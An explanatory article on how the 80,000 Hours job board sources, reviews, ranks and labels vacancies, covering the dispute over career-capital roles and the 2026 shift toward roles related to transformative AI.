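# How the 80,000 Hours Job Board Decides Which Roles to List

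## What the board is and how a role gets onto it

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. Its name refers to roughly the number of hours people work in a career. The organisation grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. It publishes articles and a podcast, advises people one-on-one, and runs a job board, a hand-picked list of publicly advertised vacancies at employers ranging from small charities to governments and large technology companies. Each listing has a short summary and a link to the employer's own advert.

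A listing is a vacancy that 80,000 Hours has chosen to show on the board. It is an endorsement of the role, not of the organisation offering it. In the board's FAQ, 80,000 Hours gives two grounds for choosing a role, and many roles meet both. One is direct impact, the good a person does through the work itself. The other is career capital, the skills, experience, knowledge, connections and credentials that help a person do more good later. Both grounds relate to a set of problem areas, which are global problems that 80,000 Hours thinks deserve more work, such as AI risk and biosecurity (the effort to prevent pandemics and biological attacks).

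AI now dominates the selection of roles. Much of the board's current policy concerns transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world on a very large scale, and some of the most disputed listings are at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), roughly 88% of users since the organisation's turn towards AI in 2025 have clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to TAI, 8% only or mostly on other roles, and 4% on a balance of the two. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, recommends it to job seekers who want the best opportunities assuming TAI arrives in the coming years. He refers people who are unsure about that timing to other boards, which offer more variety.

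### Sourcing, review and publication

The FAQ as it stood in June 2026 gives the fullest account of the process. It predates the July 2026 policy, in which 80,000 Hours changed which roles qualify but announced no change to how staff find and check them.

Staff keep a list of organisations whose vacancy pages they check regularly. They also hear of roles from outside experts, from colleagues elsewhere in 80,000 Hours and from members of the public who send in a link. In early 2022, the organisation was collecting vacancies from hundreds of sources, according to *Open position*, its advertisement for a head of the job board. A curator and an outsourced team gathered and sifted them each week, and 80,000 Hours emailed the results to more than 100,000 newsletter subscribers.

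In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that over two years it had more than halved the main staff time needed to run the board, while clicks through to vacancies doubled. It credited part of this to automation and the rest to a better user experience. The review does not list the steps the team automated, but according to the FAQ, large language models help condense job descriptions into the bullet points that users see.

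The team selects roles at the review stage, and those that pass go onto the board. When the team already knows the organisation and the type of role, a reviewer looks at the role's details for "normally less than a minute", according to the FAQ. An unfamiliar organisation or a doubtful role often gets a longer look, and the reviewer sometimes asks an outside expert or a colleague who knows the field.

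Suppose a think tank whose policy research posts have appeared on the board several times advertises another one. The reviewer already has a view of the think tank and of policy research, so they mainly need to check the topic, the level of seniority and whether anything in the description looks out of place. A minute may well be enough for that. A start-up that nobody on the team had heard of would take longer to judge, so its role would go through the slower route.

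Reviewers also have to work quickly because there are so many vacancies. In 2019, when one person worked on the board as a main job, 80,000 Hours reviewed about 20,000 vacancies and posted about 1,000, or one in twenty. In 2024 it published 5,498. If one in twenty still passed, reviewers would have had to check about 110,000 vacancies, which at a minute each would take more than 1,800 hours, or about a year's full-time work for one person. The pass rate may be quite different by now, and software or outsourced staff may filter out many vacancies before a reviewer sees them, but the estimate suggests why the team cannot spend half an hour on each advert. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the last two quarters of 2025, 12 of the organisation's 50 staff covered the job board, advising and headhunting together.

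A one-minute check can miss problems because it relies on the team's earlier opinion of the organisation and the employer's own description of the job, neither of which the reviewer verifies at the time. The organisation can change after the team has formed its opinion. A job title can also suggest one kind of work when the post consists largely of another, which is hard to discover from the advert. These errors will be concentrated among familiar employers, because their roles get the short check. In its FAQ, 80,000 Hours says that evaluating organisations and roles is difficult, and that its time and the expertise it can draw on are limited. It also asks users to research the organisations they apply to, which shifts part of the checking to applicants.

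From 2025, the team planned to rely more on the judgement of external evaluators in global health and development, climate change and animal welfare. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this might cause it to miss less established organisations and roles in those areas.

### How many roles, and how many people take them

The board grew quickly between 2020 and 2024. The listing and click counts below come from the review by 80,000 Hours, and the last column shows clicks per listing.

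| Year | Listings | Clicks | Clicks per listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

Listings tripled over these years and clicks rose more than sixfold, so the average listing now gets about twice as many clicks as it did in 2020. Growth in listings had nearly levelled off by 2024, and in September 2025 the organisation put the rate at about 5,000 listings a year.

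Far fewer people are known to have found a position this way. By the time of the review, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had landed an opportunity in 2024 that they first saw on the board, and 40 more who had done so in 2025. These opportunities include volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. The organisation thinks the true number of placements may be up to three times what it has recorded, because it hears about hires late or never. Even if the 2024 figure were tripled to 426, there would be fewer than one placement for every twelve vacancies published that year.

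A later survey of 91 hiring organisations, described in 80,000 Hours' half-year update, found around 181 more placements. Forty-five gave usable answers about the quality of applicants, and the board supplied about 20.8% of their top candidates. Median satisfaction with the board as a source of applications was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, although the number of weaker applicants had risen. This is decent evidence that the board sends employers people they want to hire, but much weaker evidence that the reviewers choose roles well, since an employer can be very happy with its applicants for a job that does little good.

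### The order in which listings appear

The board lists thousands of roles a year, so a role's position on the page matters nearly as much as whether it is listed. Staff give roles an internal rating, and three of the four sort orders described in the FAQ use it.

"New" goes strictly by the day of publication, and the rating only affects the order of some roles within a single day's batch. "Closing" ignores the rating and puts the nearest deadlines at the top. The other two orders combine rating and age in a formula that 80,000 Hours adapted from an old one used by Hacker News, a site where programmers share and vote on links. For "Recent Ranked" it is:

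score = (rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^1.8 × 1000

"Ranked" uses the same formula with an exponent of 1.1 instead of 1.8. Adding 1 to the rating means that a role rated zero still gets a score, and multiplying by 1000 makes the numbers easier to read without affecting the order. The exponent sets how fast a role sinks as it ages. When a role's age doubles, its score falls to about 29% of its previous value under "Recent Ranked" and to about 47% under "Ranked".

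80,000 Hours does not publish the rating scale, so the ratings in the following example are invented. One role has a rating of 9 and went up five working days ago. Another has a rating of 2 and went up two working days ago. Under "Recent Ranked" the older role scores 10 ÷ 5^1.8 × 1000, and since 5^1.8 is about 18.1, that gives 552. The newer role scores 3 ÷ 2^1.8 × 1000, or 862, and comes out ahead. Under "Ranked" the order reverses:

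| Sort order | Rating 9, five days old | Rating 2, two days old |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Ranked | 552 | 862 |
| Ranked | 1,703 | 1,400 |

The order depends on the ratio between the two roles' ages. With these ratings, the better role ranks first under "Recent Ranked" until it is about 1.95 times as old as the other, and under "Ranked" until it is about three times as old. At five days against two, it is 2.5 times as old, so the newer role leads under "Recent Ranked" and the better one leads under "Ranked". Two working days later, the ages are seven and four, the ratio is 1.75, and the better role also leads under "Recent Ranked", by 301 to 247. A weak role can therefore rank near the top for a few days because it is new, but a strong role that has been up for a week can still rank above it.

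During 2025 the team tried other sorting methods as part of an effort to make the most important AI roles more prominent. In the last quarter it compared alternative algorithms with the existing one. 80,000 Hours reported that the existing algorithm performed best but did not say how it measured performance.

As of August 2026, the board's front page also had filters to show only highlighted roles or to hide those tagged "Career development", which are listed mainly for the career capital they build. Users could also set up daily alerts or ask for roles matched to their background. Those who don't trust the ranking can open the listings as a spreadsheet.

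### What presence and absence mean

In its FAQ, 80,000 Hours says that a listing is a sign that the role may be among the best opportunities for some readers and deserves a closer look. Job seekers should not infer that an unlisted role is less promising than the listed ones. The organisation also tells users there is a good chance that their best option is not on the board.

Treating a vacancy's absence from the board as neutral is a little too generous if taken literally. A vacancy can be missing because nobody on the team saw it or because a reviewer turned it down, and in 2019 reviewers turned down about 19,000. A rejection carries some information, but the board does not publish its rejections, so an outsider can seldom tell one from an oversight. Treating absence as neutral is therefore sensible for most vacancies. It is least appropriate where a published rule explains the absence,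 as with the senior and mid-career roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change that the board stopped posting in July 2026.

The team is also more likely to overlook some kinds of roles than others. 80,000 Hours expects the board to underrepresent roles in problem areas where it has less expertise, and roles at new organisations it has not heard of yet. Very large employers advertise more vacancies than the team can read through to pick out the best. The board lists a fair number of remote jobs open to people anywhere, but the team finds it harder to find roles based outside the United States and Britain, and is less able to vet adverts in languages other than English. For similar reasons, 80,000 Hours warns users not to treat the number of listings in a problem area as a measure of how important it considers the problem.

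Another gap is that the board lists only publicly advertised vacancies. In comments on the EA Forum, Barnes estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the EA movement happen without a public posting. This is one insider's impression, not a count, but if it is even roughly right, experienced people who rely on the board will miss most senior openings at EA organisations. Barnes also thinks that almost all impactful roles are outside these organisations. He wrote that the board tries to find the most promising of those roles, "but we won't catch everything".

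Anyone can suggest a role through a form linked from the FAQ, which asks for the link and any supporting information. The team then considers the role for listing. People can also report missing problem areas or leave general feedback anonymously. A separate form lets anyone tell 80,000 Hours that it is promoting a role that foreseeably causes serious harm. Barnes has also invited readers to point out any listed job at an AI company that they believe is about safety in name only. Reviewers look only briefly at a familiar employer's advert, so someone who knows the team behind a vacancy may well notice a problem that the review missed.

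## Direct impact and career capital as grounds for listing

A role needs to meet only one of the board's two grounds, direct impact or career capital. To qualify on career capital, a role has to give the person something useful for work on one of the problem areas, so an impressive line on a CV isn't enough.

Barnes gives the examples of learning about policy at a think tank and getting AI security experience at a cybersecurity organisation. A junior analyst at a housing think tank, for instance, would do nothing about AI risk, but would learn how officials make decisions and how to write briefings they will read, which would be useful in a later AI policy job. Similarly, someone who has learned to secure AI systems for ordinary commercial clients could later protect systems whose theft would be far more dangerous.

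80,000 Hours says in its FAQ that it expects career capital to be the main attraction of many roles, including those listed under "Career development". It adds that career capital is a primary benefit of entry-level and junior jobs directly in the problem areas. Since July 2026, career capital has also been the reason for keeping junior non-TAI roles. The FAQ also says that small organisations often have to build a strong team before they can achieve much, so even a job at a promising one may do most of its good later.

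The value of a role listed for career capital depends heavily on what the person does next. 80,000 Hours publishes no formula for this, but a simple one shows the structure:

expected value = direct impact + (chance of moving on to priority work × good done there)

Suppose a think tank role has a direct impact of 1, in invented units, and prepares people for later work worth 20. If half of those who take the role move on to that work, the role is worth 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11. If only one in twenty does, it is worth 2. A job with a direct impact of 6 and no later benefit would be worse than the think tank role in the first case and better in the second. People who wrongly believe their job is already high-impact have less reason to move on, so telling users why a role is on the board can change how much good the listing does.

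### The dispute over labels

In 2022 the head of EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation, published a short post on the EA Forum called *The 80k job board has too much variance*. He thought some of the jobs had negligible value, others were among the best he knew of, and a few were probably harmful. 80,000 Hours listed jobs for different reasons and said little about which reason applied to each. He suggested splitting the board into several based on how strongly 80,000 Hours endorsed each organisation.

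Yonatan Cale, a software developer who coaches other developers in EA, wrote in the thread that he had only just learned that the board listed some jobs for building career capital. He worried that people were taking these jobs because they thought they were high-impact. Niel Bowerman, then the board's director, pointed out that the first line below the board's title said that some roles directly addressed pressing problems while others might help build career capital. He asked for ideas on making this clearer, but said that giving a guess at the balance for each role "isn't feasible for various reasons unfortunately". Cale answered that he had missed the line for years, as had others he had spoken to.

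Cale then ran a Twitter poll aimed at the EA community, and in September 2022 he set out his criticism in a longer forum post. In the poll, he told people that the board also listed jobs meant to build career capital, with no way to tell these from the others, and asked whether they had known this and whether it was important. Of 140 votes, 55% were for "didn't know" and "important". The other three combinations got about 15% each, so roughly 70% of voters hadn't known.

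That is decent evidence that the line under the title wasn't working. Close to a hundred people had missed its message, in a community where 80,000 Hours is well known. The percentages are much less reliable, because the voters selected themselves and people surprised by the news may have been more likely to vote. The wording also presented the situation as a problem before voters could say whether they thought it was one. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The poll also didn't cover whether voters had used the board, let alone whether they had taken a job under a false impression, which is the harm Cale feared.

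Kush (kush kan on the forum), who had just taken over running the board, explained Bowerman's answer. He wrote that very few roles fit neatly into one category and that the mix is really hard to work out in advance. He added that all the roles the team considered most impactful were also great for career capital, and that a great person could have a lot of impact even in a job that was mostly about building a career.

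Another forum user illustrated the difficulty with a junior government job that involves writing papers on emerging technology that nobody important will read. The job has little direct impact at first. It may have more if the person turns out to be good at it, but even then much of its value is career capital. Others added that the same job can be a stepping stone for one person and a chance to do a lot of good immediately for another.

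These are good reasons not to publish a score for each role, but weaker reasons not to use a rough label. One user proposed three categories: mainly direct impact, mainly career capital, and both, with neither clearly dominant. This user argued that whoever adds a role has a reason for adding it, and so should know which category fits. The government post would go under "both", and nobody would have to estimate the proportions. If Kush was right about how few roles are clear cases, most of the board would end up under "both", and the label would be useful only for the remaining roles. It would still have helped with the roles that worried Cale most, which were those listed mainly for career capital.

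Some people also worried that separating the jobs would offend employers. The head of EA Funds had heard from staff that managing relationships with organisations was the main reason for not doing so, and he suspected that they were accepting less impact to avoid discomfort. The user with the government example thought it would be rude to tell partners, in effect, that their work did little good and that recruits would learn what they could and leave. Cale doubted that employers outside EA would mind, since "you'll learn a lot there" could even be a compliment. Someone else pointed out that career capital need not mean leaving, because a junior official may use it to become a senior one.

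The worry is now much less warranted. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote openly that it sees the main value of junior non-TAI roles differently from the organisations offering them, because it hopes people will later use their skills on TAI.

### The case for keeping career-capital roles

Cale preferred a board that aimed to include only high-impact jobs. Some people agreed, including one who said he didn't use the board but would be more likely to if 80,000 Hours at least tried to restrict it to roles with a significant positive impact.

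Another user, early in his career, was grateful for the career-capital roles because he didn't want to follow dozens of separate job alerts to find them. He worked at the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby group, and described a colleague who had left it to run the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a much more relevant job by EA standards. A board restricted to direct impact would not have listed her earlier job. He found it fairly easy to tell the two kinds of role apart, because one with no clear link to a top problem was usually there for career capital, but he still leaned towards labelling them.

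Cale replied that finding a job that builds career capital is easy, at least for software engineers, and that he needed 80,000 Hours for the much harder task of finding impactful ones. He also pointed out that the rule of thumb can fail, because a role related to a top problem may also be listed for career capital.

80,000 Hours' marketing also brings in many people who know little about EA. One commenter argued that if these newcomers mistake a stepping stone for a high-impact job and then lose touch, the listing achieves almost nothing, and they may take the job from someone who would have used the experience later. In the formula above, these newcomers have a low chance of moving on. The argument is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had figures on how often this happened. It is also a much stronger argument against unlabelled career-capital roles than against labelled ones.

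### The tag, the filter and the complaint of 2026

Kush had already updated the FAQ to explain the reasons for listing roles. He also planned to add a line at the top of the board, links to forum discussion of each organisation, and a visual mark for the organisations that 80,000 Hours recommended most. Cale welcomed the plans but doubted that people read FAQs, and suggested watching users browse the site to find out.

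The team went beyond a clearer FAQ by adding a "Career development" category to the menu of problem areas, a tag on the roles in that category, and a filter to remove them. Cale was delighted and wrote that he would no longer take a job in the mistaken belief that 80,000 Hours rated it as high-impact. On 11 September 2023, he marked his criticism as mostly resolved. In July 2024, the head of EA Funds added a note to his own post saying that changes to the interface had largely met his concerns.

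The agreement ended on 20 August 2026, a month after 80,000 Hours announced its new policy on non-TAI roles, when Cale added to his old post that the board looked misleading to him again. In a comment, he complained that it still listed opportunities outside the most pressing problems and that the explanation was "hidden in a tiny sub menu". He couldn't remember whether the filter had been more visible when it was new. Barnes replied that he wouldn't call the feature hidden, since every role in the category carries the tag and the explanation also appears in the commonly used "Areas" menu. He thought the layout and the FAQ let the board share such roles without too much risk of misunderstanding.

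In May 2025, the job board's front page already had an "Exclude career development roles" filter under "Other filters". In August 2026, the filter was under the same heading, with its name shortened to "Exclude career development". In both versions, the board showed career development roles unless the user chose to exclude them.

Cale's complaint has some merit, although Barnes is right that a user who looks at a tagged role can see the tag. The name "Career development" is ambiguous, and a newcomer could easily take it for a promise of good training in a high-impact job. The line at the top of the page distinguished the two kinds of role in 2022, but by May 2025 it described all the jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your ...". In its July announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to make its view of junior non-TAI roles clearer on the board, but the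 front page had no note about it in August.

### Highlighted roles

A newer filter, "Show only highlighted roles", appears next to the career development filter. It was not on the front page in May 2025. The FAQ does not define "highlighted", and the best clue to its meaning is a comment by Barnes about the organisation's turn towards AI in 2025. He wrote that the best roles on the board can be much more impactful than the others, and that the team had "some guess at which roles these are" from conversations with experts and wanted to feature them more strongly.

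Staff, with expert advice, therefore probably consider a highlighted role among the best on the board. 80,000 Hours does not say what share of roles it highlights, or whether it bases highlights on the internal ratings it uses to sort listings. Readers also cannot tell from a highlight whether 80,000 Hours listed a role for its direct impact or its career capital, since it could in principle highlight a role for the career capital it offers.

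Probably Good, another careers organisation, also has a "highlighted" filter on its job board. In the comments on *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (Hasselblad, 2026), it explained that the filter selects roles where there is more confidence in the impact, about 20% of those on its board. "Highlighted" may not mean the same thing on the 80,000 Hours board.

The board that Hasselblad describes, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism and includes most of the full-time roles from 80,000 Hours. It comes closer to what Cale's supporters asked for because it has a field called "Routes to impact". In May 2026, that field listed "Direct high impact on an important cause" and engagement with EA for a product job at 80,000 Hours itself. Such broad labels are evidently practical but not necessarily accurate, and Kush's point about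 mixed roles applies to them too.

### What the tag leaves unclear

The "Career development" tag marks the roles most clearly listed for career capital. According to the board's wording, as quoted by Cale, the category is for opportunities that "aren't directly focused on" the problems 80,000 Hours expects to be most pressing. A user who sees the tag on a think tank post knows that the main reason to take the job is what it could lead to later.

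This wording sorts roles by subject, but the two grounds for listing, direct impact and career capital, concern where a role's value lies. The difference matters little for most senior jobs, but it does matter for junior jobs in a priority area. These are directly focused on a pressing problem and so fall outside the career capital category, even though 80,000 Hours regards career capital as a primary benefit of them. A research assistant's post at a biosecurity organisation could be on the board because the research is urgent, because the post trains future researchers, or both, and an applicant can't tell which from the absence of a tag.

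Barnes found that 113 of the 287 biosecurity roles the board posted in 2025 (39%) were open only to entry-level or junior applicants. Another 31 were open to both junior and mid-career people. Unless these roles also carry the career development tag, someone who ticks "Exclude career development" in the hope of seeing only jobs with high direct impact will still see all of them.

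## Which problem areas and seniority levels qualify

A role's eligibility for the board depends on both its problem area and the experience it requires. The board tags roles as entry-level, junior (one to four years' experience), mid-career (five to nine) or senior (ten or more). In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, which it calls non-TAI areas. It still posts entry-level and junior roles in those areas, and it did not change its rules for other areas.

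| Problem area | Entry-level and junior | Mid-career and senior |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | Yes | Yes |
| Biosecurity, nuclear security | Yes | Yes |
| Macrostrategy, building effective altruism | Yes | Yes |
| Global health, animal welfare, climate change | Yes, on slightly wider criteria than before | No |

Macrostrategy is research on big-picture questions, such as which problems matter most. "Yes" means only that reviewers will consider a role. The role must still reach the bar, which is the level of expected value the board requires. Roles at AI companies face further limits.

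Suppose a malaria charity advertises for a country director with twelve years' experience. Reviewers could have listed the role in June 2026, but now they can't, however good the charity is. The charity is also hiring a research assistant with a year's experience to estimate how many deaths each of its programmes prevents. This role is eligible because the assistant would learn to reason about expected value, which is also useful in TAI work.

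A think tank job for a senior researcher studying how AI will change factory farming would also be eligible. Although the post is senior and concerns animals, 80,000 Hours counts work on AI's effects on animals as TAI-related. In July 2026, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a similar post, a senior role on AI and animals at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, under both AI safety and animal welfare.

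Roles that span the dividing line are harder to place. 80,000 Hours did not say in its announcement what happens to a non-TAI role open to both junior and mid-career applicants. Barnes's figures for biosecurity suggest how common such roles may be. A forum user had written that the field often selects for people with a lot of experience, and Barnes replied with a count of the biosecurity roles the board had posted so far in 2025:

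| Experience tag | Biosecurity roles |
|---|---|
| Entry-level | 32 |
| Entry-level and junior | 12 |
| Junior | 69 |
| Junior and mid-career | 31 |
| Mid-career | 73 |
| Mid-career and senior | 20 |
| Senior | 40 |
| Multiple levels | 10 |
| Total | 287 |

Biosecurity roles qualify at every seniority level. If the non-TAI rule had applied to them, 80,000 Hours would have excluded 133 (46%) and kept 113, with another 41 in doubt. The proportions may differ for global health roles.

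The tags show who may apply but not who gets hired. The user replied to Barnes that many full-time "junior" roles were also open to senior candidates or required a master's degree or PhD. The user estimated that a young person without a PhD could compete for at most five to ten of the entry-level positions then available. Another commenter suggested checking how much experience the people hired had. Barnes cautioned that the board misses some biosecurity roles and that its values shape what it posts.

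### How the scope narrowed

80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016 but continued to work on other areas. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term it used internally for AI that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to the announcement, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025), the organisation would choose work by how much it helps AI go better, rather than by how AI-related it is.

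This test explains why a biosecurity role doesn't need to involve AI. Powerful AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and better defences against pandemics would help even if the people building them weren't thinking about AI. Barnes applied similar reasoning to nuclear security and building effective altruism. In the other areas, he still wanted to list the top roles, because they could benefit from talented people who were a great fit.

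The higher bar mostly affected how the team spent its time. In April 2025 Bowerman, by then chief executive, said the bar would be slightly higher for jobs unrelated to AI safety. The team would free up staff time for AI and related areas by automating more of its selection in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He expected the board to list fewer roles in those three areas as a result.

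At that stage, 80,000 Hours saw little conflict between listing non-AI jobs and finding AI jobs. Writing an article on malaria takes time away from writing about AI, but adding a malaria job to the board takes very little time. That was a good reason to keep such jobs, and it would still have been one in July 2026 if staff time had been the only concern. But Barnes based the case for the new rule on what the board recommends. If experienced people would do much more good in TAI roles, recommending other roles could lead them to do less good, even if listing those roles took no staff time.

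### Barnes's argument

In the July announcement from 80,000 Hours, Barnes says it is quite plausible that TAI will arrive within five years and quite likely that it will have arrived by 2040. He became more confident after models from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos improved faster than he expected.

Because there is so little time, he thinks TAI is relatively unlikely to go well by default. AI safety, biosecurity and macrostrategy are also still very neglected, so there is plenty for more people to do. If AI progress stalled, jobs in other areas would become relatively more important, but he considers a stall very unlikely. He also argues that experienced people can change areas, since every area needs operations, strategy and communications, and concludes that they would have significantly more impact in TAI roles. He thinks making the arrival of TAI go well is the most important thing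 even for human health and animal welfare.

Barnes doesn't put numbers on this, but invented ones show what the conclusion depends on. Suppose a TAI role does 30 units of good if TAI arrives soon and 2 if progress stalls, while a global health role does 5 and 10 in those same cases. For someone equally good at both jobs, the TAI role has the higher expected value if the chance of TAI arriving soon is above 24%. That threshold rises to 47% if the person would be half as effective in the TAI role, and to 79% if they would be a quarter as effective.

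With these numbers, someone could doubt Barnes's timelines quite a lot and still accept his conclusion for a good all-round manager. The conclusion is much less secure for a specialist who would be starting again. It also depends heavily on the 30, the hardest number to estimate.

### Personal fit and tractability

Barnes anticipates the objection that some people's best opportunities lie outside TAI. He replies that a person's fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the problem area. He adds that any bar will exclude some people's best option, and he accepts this in order to be clear about which roles the board's team thinks are best.

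This argument is convincing for a finance director, but less so for a malaria epidemiologist or an expert on farmed fish welfare, because much of what these specialists have learned in fifteen years is specific to their field. The board still directs recent graduates to non-TAI roles, though they would lose much less by switching.

Barnes has also written that well-qualified people fail to get jobs in EA and AI safety because the roles often require "high context" and a particular set of skills, and because organisations can find it very hard to absorb more staff. A health charity's operations director may be able to do the work at an AI safety organisation and still not get the job. If so, leaving senior health roles off the board removes a good option for that person without providing a better one. Such cases don't refute Barnes's argument, which is about expected value across many users,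 but they reduce the gain.

He covers tractability, or how much progress extra effort produces, in only one sentence. He grants that non-TAI work remains much more tractable but thinks the urgency and importance of TAI outweigh this. He may well be right, but that depends on the size of the two effects, and he doesn't estimate either. The difference in tractability could be large. A charity that distributes bednets can count them and estimate the lives saved, while someone working on AI policy may never learn whether their work changed anything.

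### The wider dispute of 2025

In the comments on the 2025 announcement by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman, Zach Groff argued that central EA organisations should not commit themselves to a single cause. He worked on AI full-time and thought it was probably the most pressing problem. But he also thought that ranking existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) above everything else requires giving great weight to future generations. It might even require "fanatical" views, on which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a nearly certain smaller one. Because these views are uncertain, he wanted to leave some room for causes that don't rely on them.

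Arden Koehler, who led the organisation's web team, replied that the risks from AI are high enough that putting them first doesn't require fanaticism, though it may require some concern for future people. Groff found this reasonable but still disagreed. The two had fairly similar views on AI itself and disagreed mainly about how much an organisation should hedge when it serves people with many different views.

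Groff also pointed out that shorter timelines don't by themselves make AI more dangerous. Barnes's 2026 argument is a partial answer, since less time to prepare makes a good outcome less likely. But the rapid progress he cites is much better evidence about when transformative AI will arrive than about how badly it will go.

Another commenter, Rockwell, valued the new direction but would have preferred a separate organisation to pursue it, with at least a lean version of the old 80,000 Hours preserved. Rockwell argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building an audience and trust as a career service covering many causes, and that smaller projects couldn't replace it quickly. Rockwell added that if TAI was only five years away, nuclear and biosecurity experts needed to be doing their best work now, whatever they thought about AI, and people would still be needed to reduce suffering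 in the time left.

Cody Fenwick, replying for 80,000 Hours, agreed with Rockwell about nuclear and biosecurity work, and the board still lists roles in both areas at every seniority level. He also agreed that reducing existing suffering was incredibly valuable, but thought the organisation's next efforts should go to AI. The 2026 rule goes further against Rockwell's wishes by removing experienced roles in global health and animal welfare from the board.

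Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to the organisation's reputation if AI levelled off at impressive but non-transformative capabilities. Koehler accepted that it might suffer, but said she would still feel good about the organisation having shared its uncertain views at the time. The progress Barnes cites makes an early plateau look less likely than it did then. Even so, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, includes a decades-long plateau among the three scenarios he describes in an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*. He argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and that career stage affects when a person can do the most good.

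### What the click figures show

Barnes thought the new rule was unlikely to drive many users away, because 88% of users already clicked only or mostly on TAI-relevant roles. He added that a fall in engagement wouldn't be a sufficient reason to keep posting roles that seemed less promising.

This figure is useful for predicting how many current users might leave, but it is a much weaker guide to what people would want from a broader board, because users can only click on roles that are listed. In late June 2024, before the change, the 80,000 Hours board had 897 roles. The three non-TAI areas accounted for up to 317 (35%), including 202 in global health and development, compared with 264 in AI safety and policy. From 2025 the team put less effort into finding non-TAI roles and featured the best AI roles more prominently. Some people who wanted global health jobs may have stopped visiting,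 and would then be missing from the later figures.

The mix of listings can have a large effect on which roles users open. If users with no preference each open five listings at random, and 65% of the listings are TAI-relevant, about 76% of users will open mostly TAI-relevant roles. If 75% of the listings are TAI-relevant, about 90% will, slightly more than the figure Barnes reports.

Real users probably aren't this indifferent. Random clicking would give about a third of users a three-to-two split, but only 4% clicked on a balance of TAI-relevant and other roles. Most users therefore either have a definite preference or open very few roles. Comparing clicks per listing in each area before and after March 2025 would separate demand from supply much better.

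### Junior roles and their employers

Under the July rule, the board promotes some jobs because they could prepare people for TAI work, which isn't why the employers are hiring. A global health charity, for example, hires a junior analyst to improve its health programmes. Barnes's example of a skill that would carry over is calibration, which means holding beliefs with a confidence that matches how often they turn out to be right. He says many EA charities in global health and animal welfare value it unusually highly.

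Barnes thinks the organisations are still better off if the jobs are posted. He is probably right, since an employer gets more applicants and can ask them about their plans. But the charity loses out later if the analyst leaves just as they become really useful, and it must also look elsewhere to hire the analyst's manager. In the employer survey, the board supplied about a fifth of top candidates, so losing it could hurt. 80,000 Hours did not break that figure down by problem area.

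Short timelines also weaken the case for these junior roles. Someone who starts a three-year job at the end of 2026 will finish at the end of 2029. They will then have about eighteen months to use what they learned if TAI arrives in mid-2031, but more than ten years if it arrives in 2040. A note to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* puts a higher probability on AGI arriving between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but puts neither above 50%. Building career capital could therefore still be worthwhile, but long training posts are riskier.

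Global health employers have also become less prominent on parts of the site. In June 2024, GiveDirectly, Malaria Consortium, One Acre Fund and Evidence Action were among the eight employers named in the board's organisation filter, with 63 roles between them. A more recent version of 80,000 Hours' organisations page had 54 entries, none tagged global health, animal welfare or climate change. The page may cover only featured employers, so this doesn't mean junior roles in these areas had disappeared. Barnes said in July that the total number of non-TAI roles had not fallen dramatically, and that the wider early-career criteria would partly make up for the loss.

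### Where other job seekers can look

Barnes acknowledges that, on some reasonable views, non-TAI roles could be just as impactful, and that "we could be wrong". 80,000 Hours therefore now links more prominently to three other boards and has worked with them so they can keep supporting the employers it used to list.

Probably Good has the widest coverage. In 2026, it reported more than 1,600 roles, and users can tailor its email alerts to their interests. It is the most natural place for the malaria charity's country director post. Animal Advocacy Careers specialises in animal welfare. The EA Opportunities Board focuses on EA organisations across all cause areas, and began adding full-time roles in April 2026 with help from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good.

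These boards make the new rule much less of a problem for people who know about them, but Rockwell's worry about reach still applies. According to Hasselblad, the EA Opportunities Board had about 7,900 visitors in July 2026, up from 1,500 a month at the start of 2025, and about 45% of them, or roughly 3,600 people, clicked through to a role. The 80,000 Hours board averaged about 80,000 clicks a month in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable because one person can click many times, but an employer who moves a senior vacancy from the 80,000 Hours board to the EA Opportunities Board will probably reach far fewer people.

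## When possible harm rules a role out

A role in a qualifying problem area can still be rejected because of the harm it might do. According to the FAQ, a listing doesn't mean 80,000 Hours approves of the employer's other vacancies, or even of its overall mission. People in a large organisation do very different things, some good and some bad, and many of the organisations with the most influence over the top problems are controversial. Excluding them all would mean missing a lot of useful work.

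According to its FAQ as of June 2026, 80,000 Hours thinks it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm "for the greater good". A job that does little direct harm at a harmful organisation can be worth taking if the work itself is very useful, if the person could make the organisation less harmful, or if the skills would let them do much more good later. But the job should be significantly better than the person's other options, because working there could change their values or signal support for the harmful work.

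Suppose a security engineer has offers from an AI company she considers harmful and a nonprofit she admires. If the two jobs look about equally useful, this advice favours the nonprofit.

### What the board refuses to list

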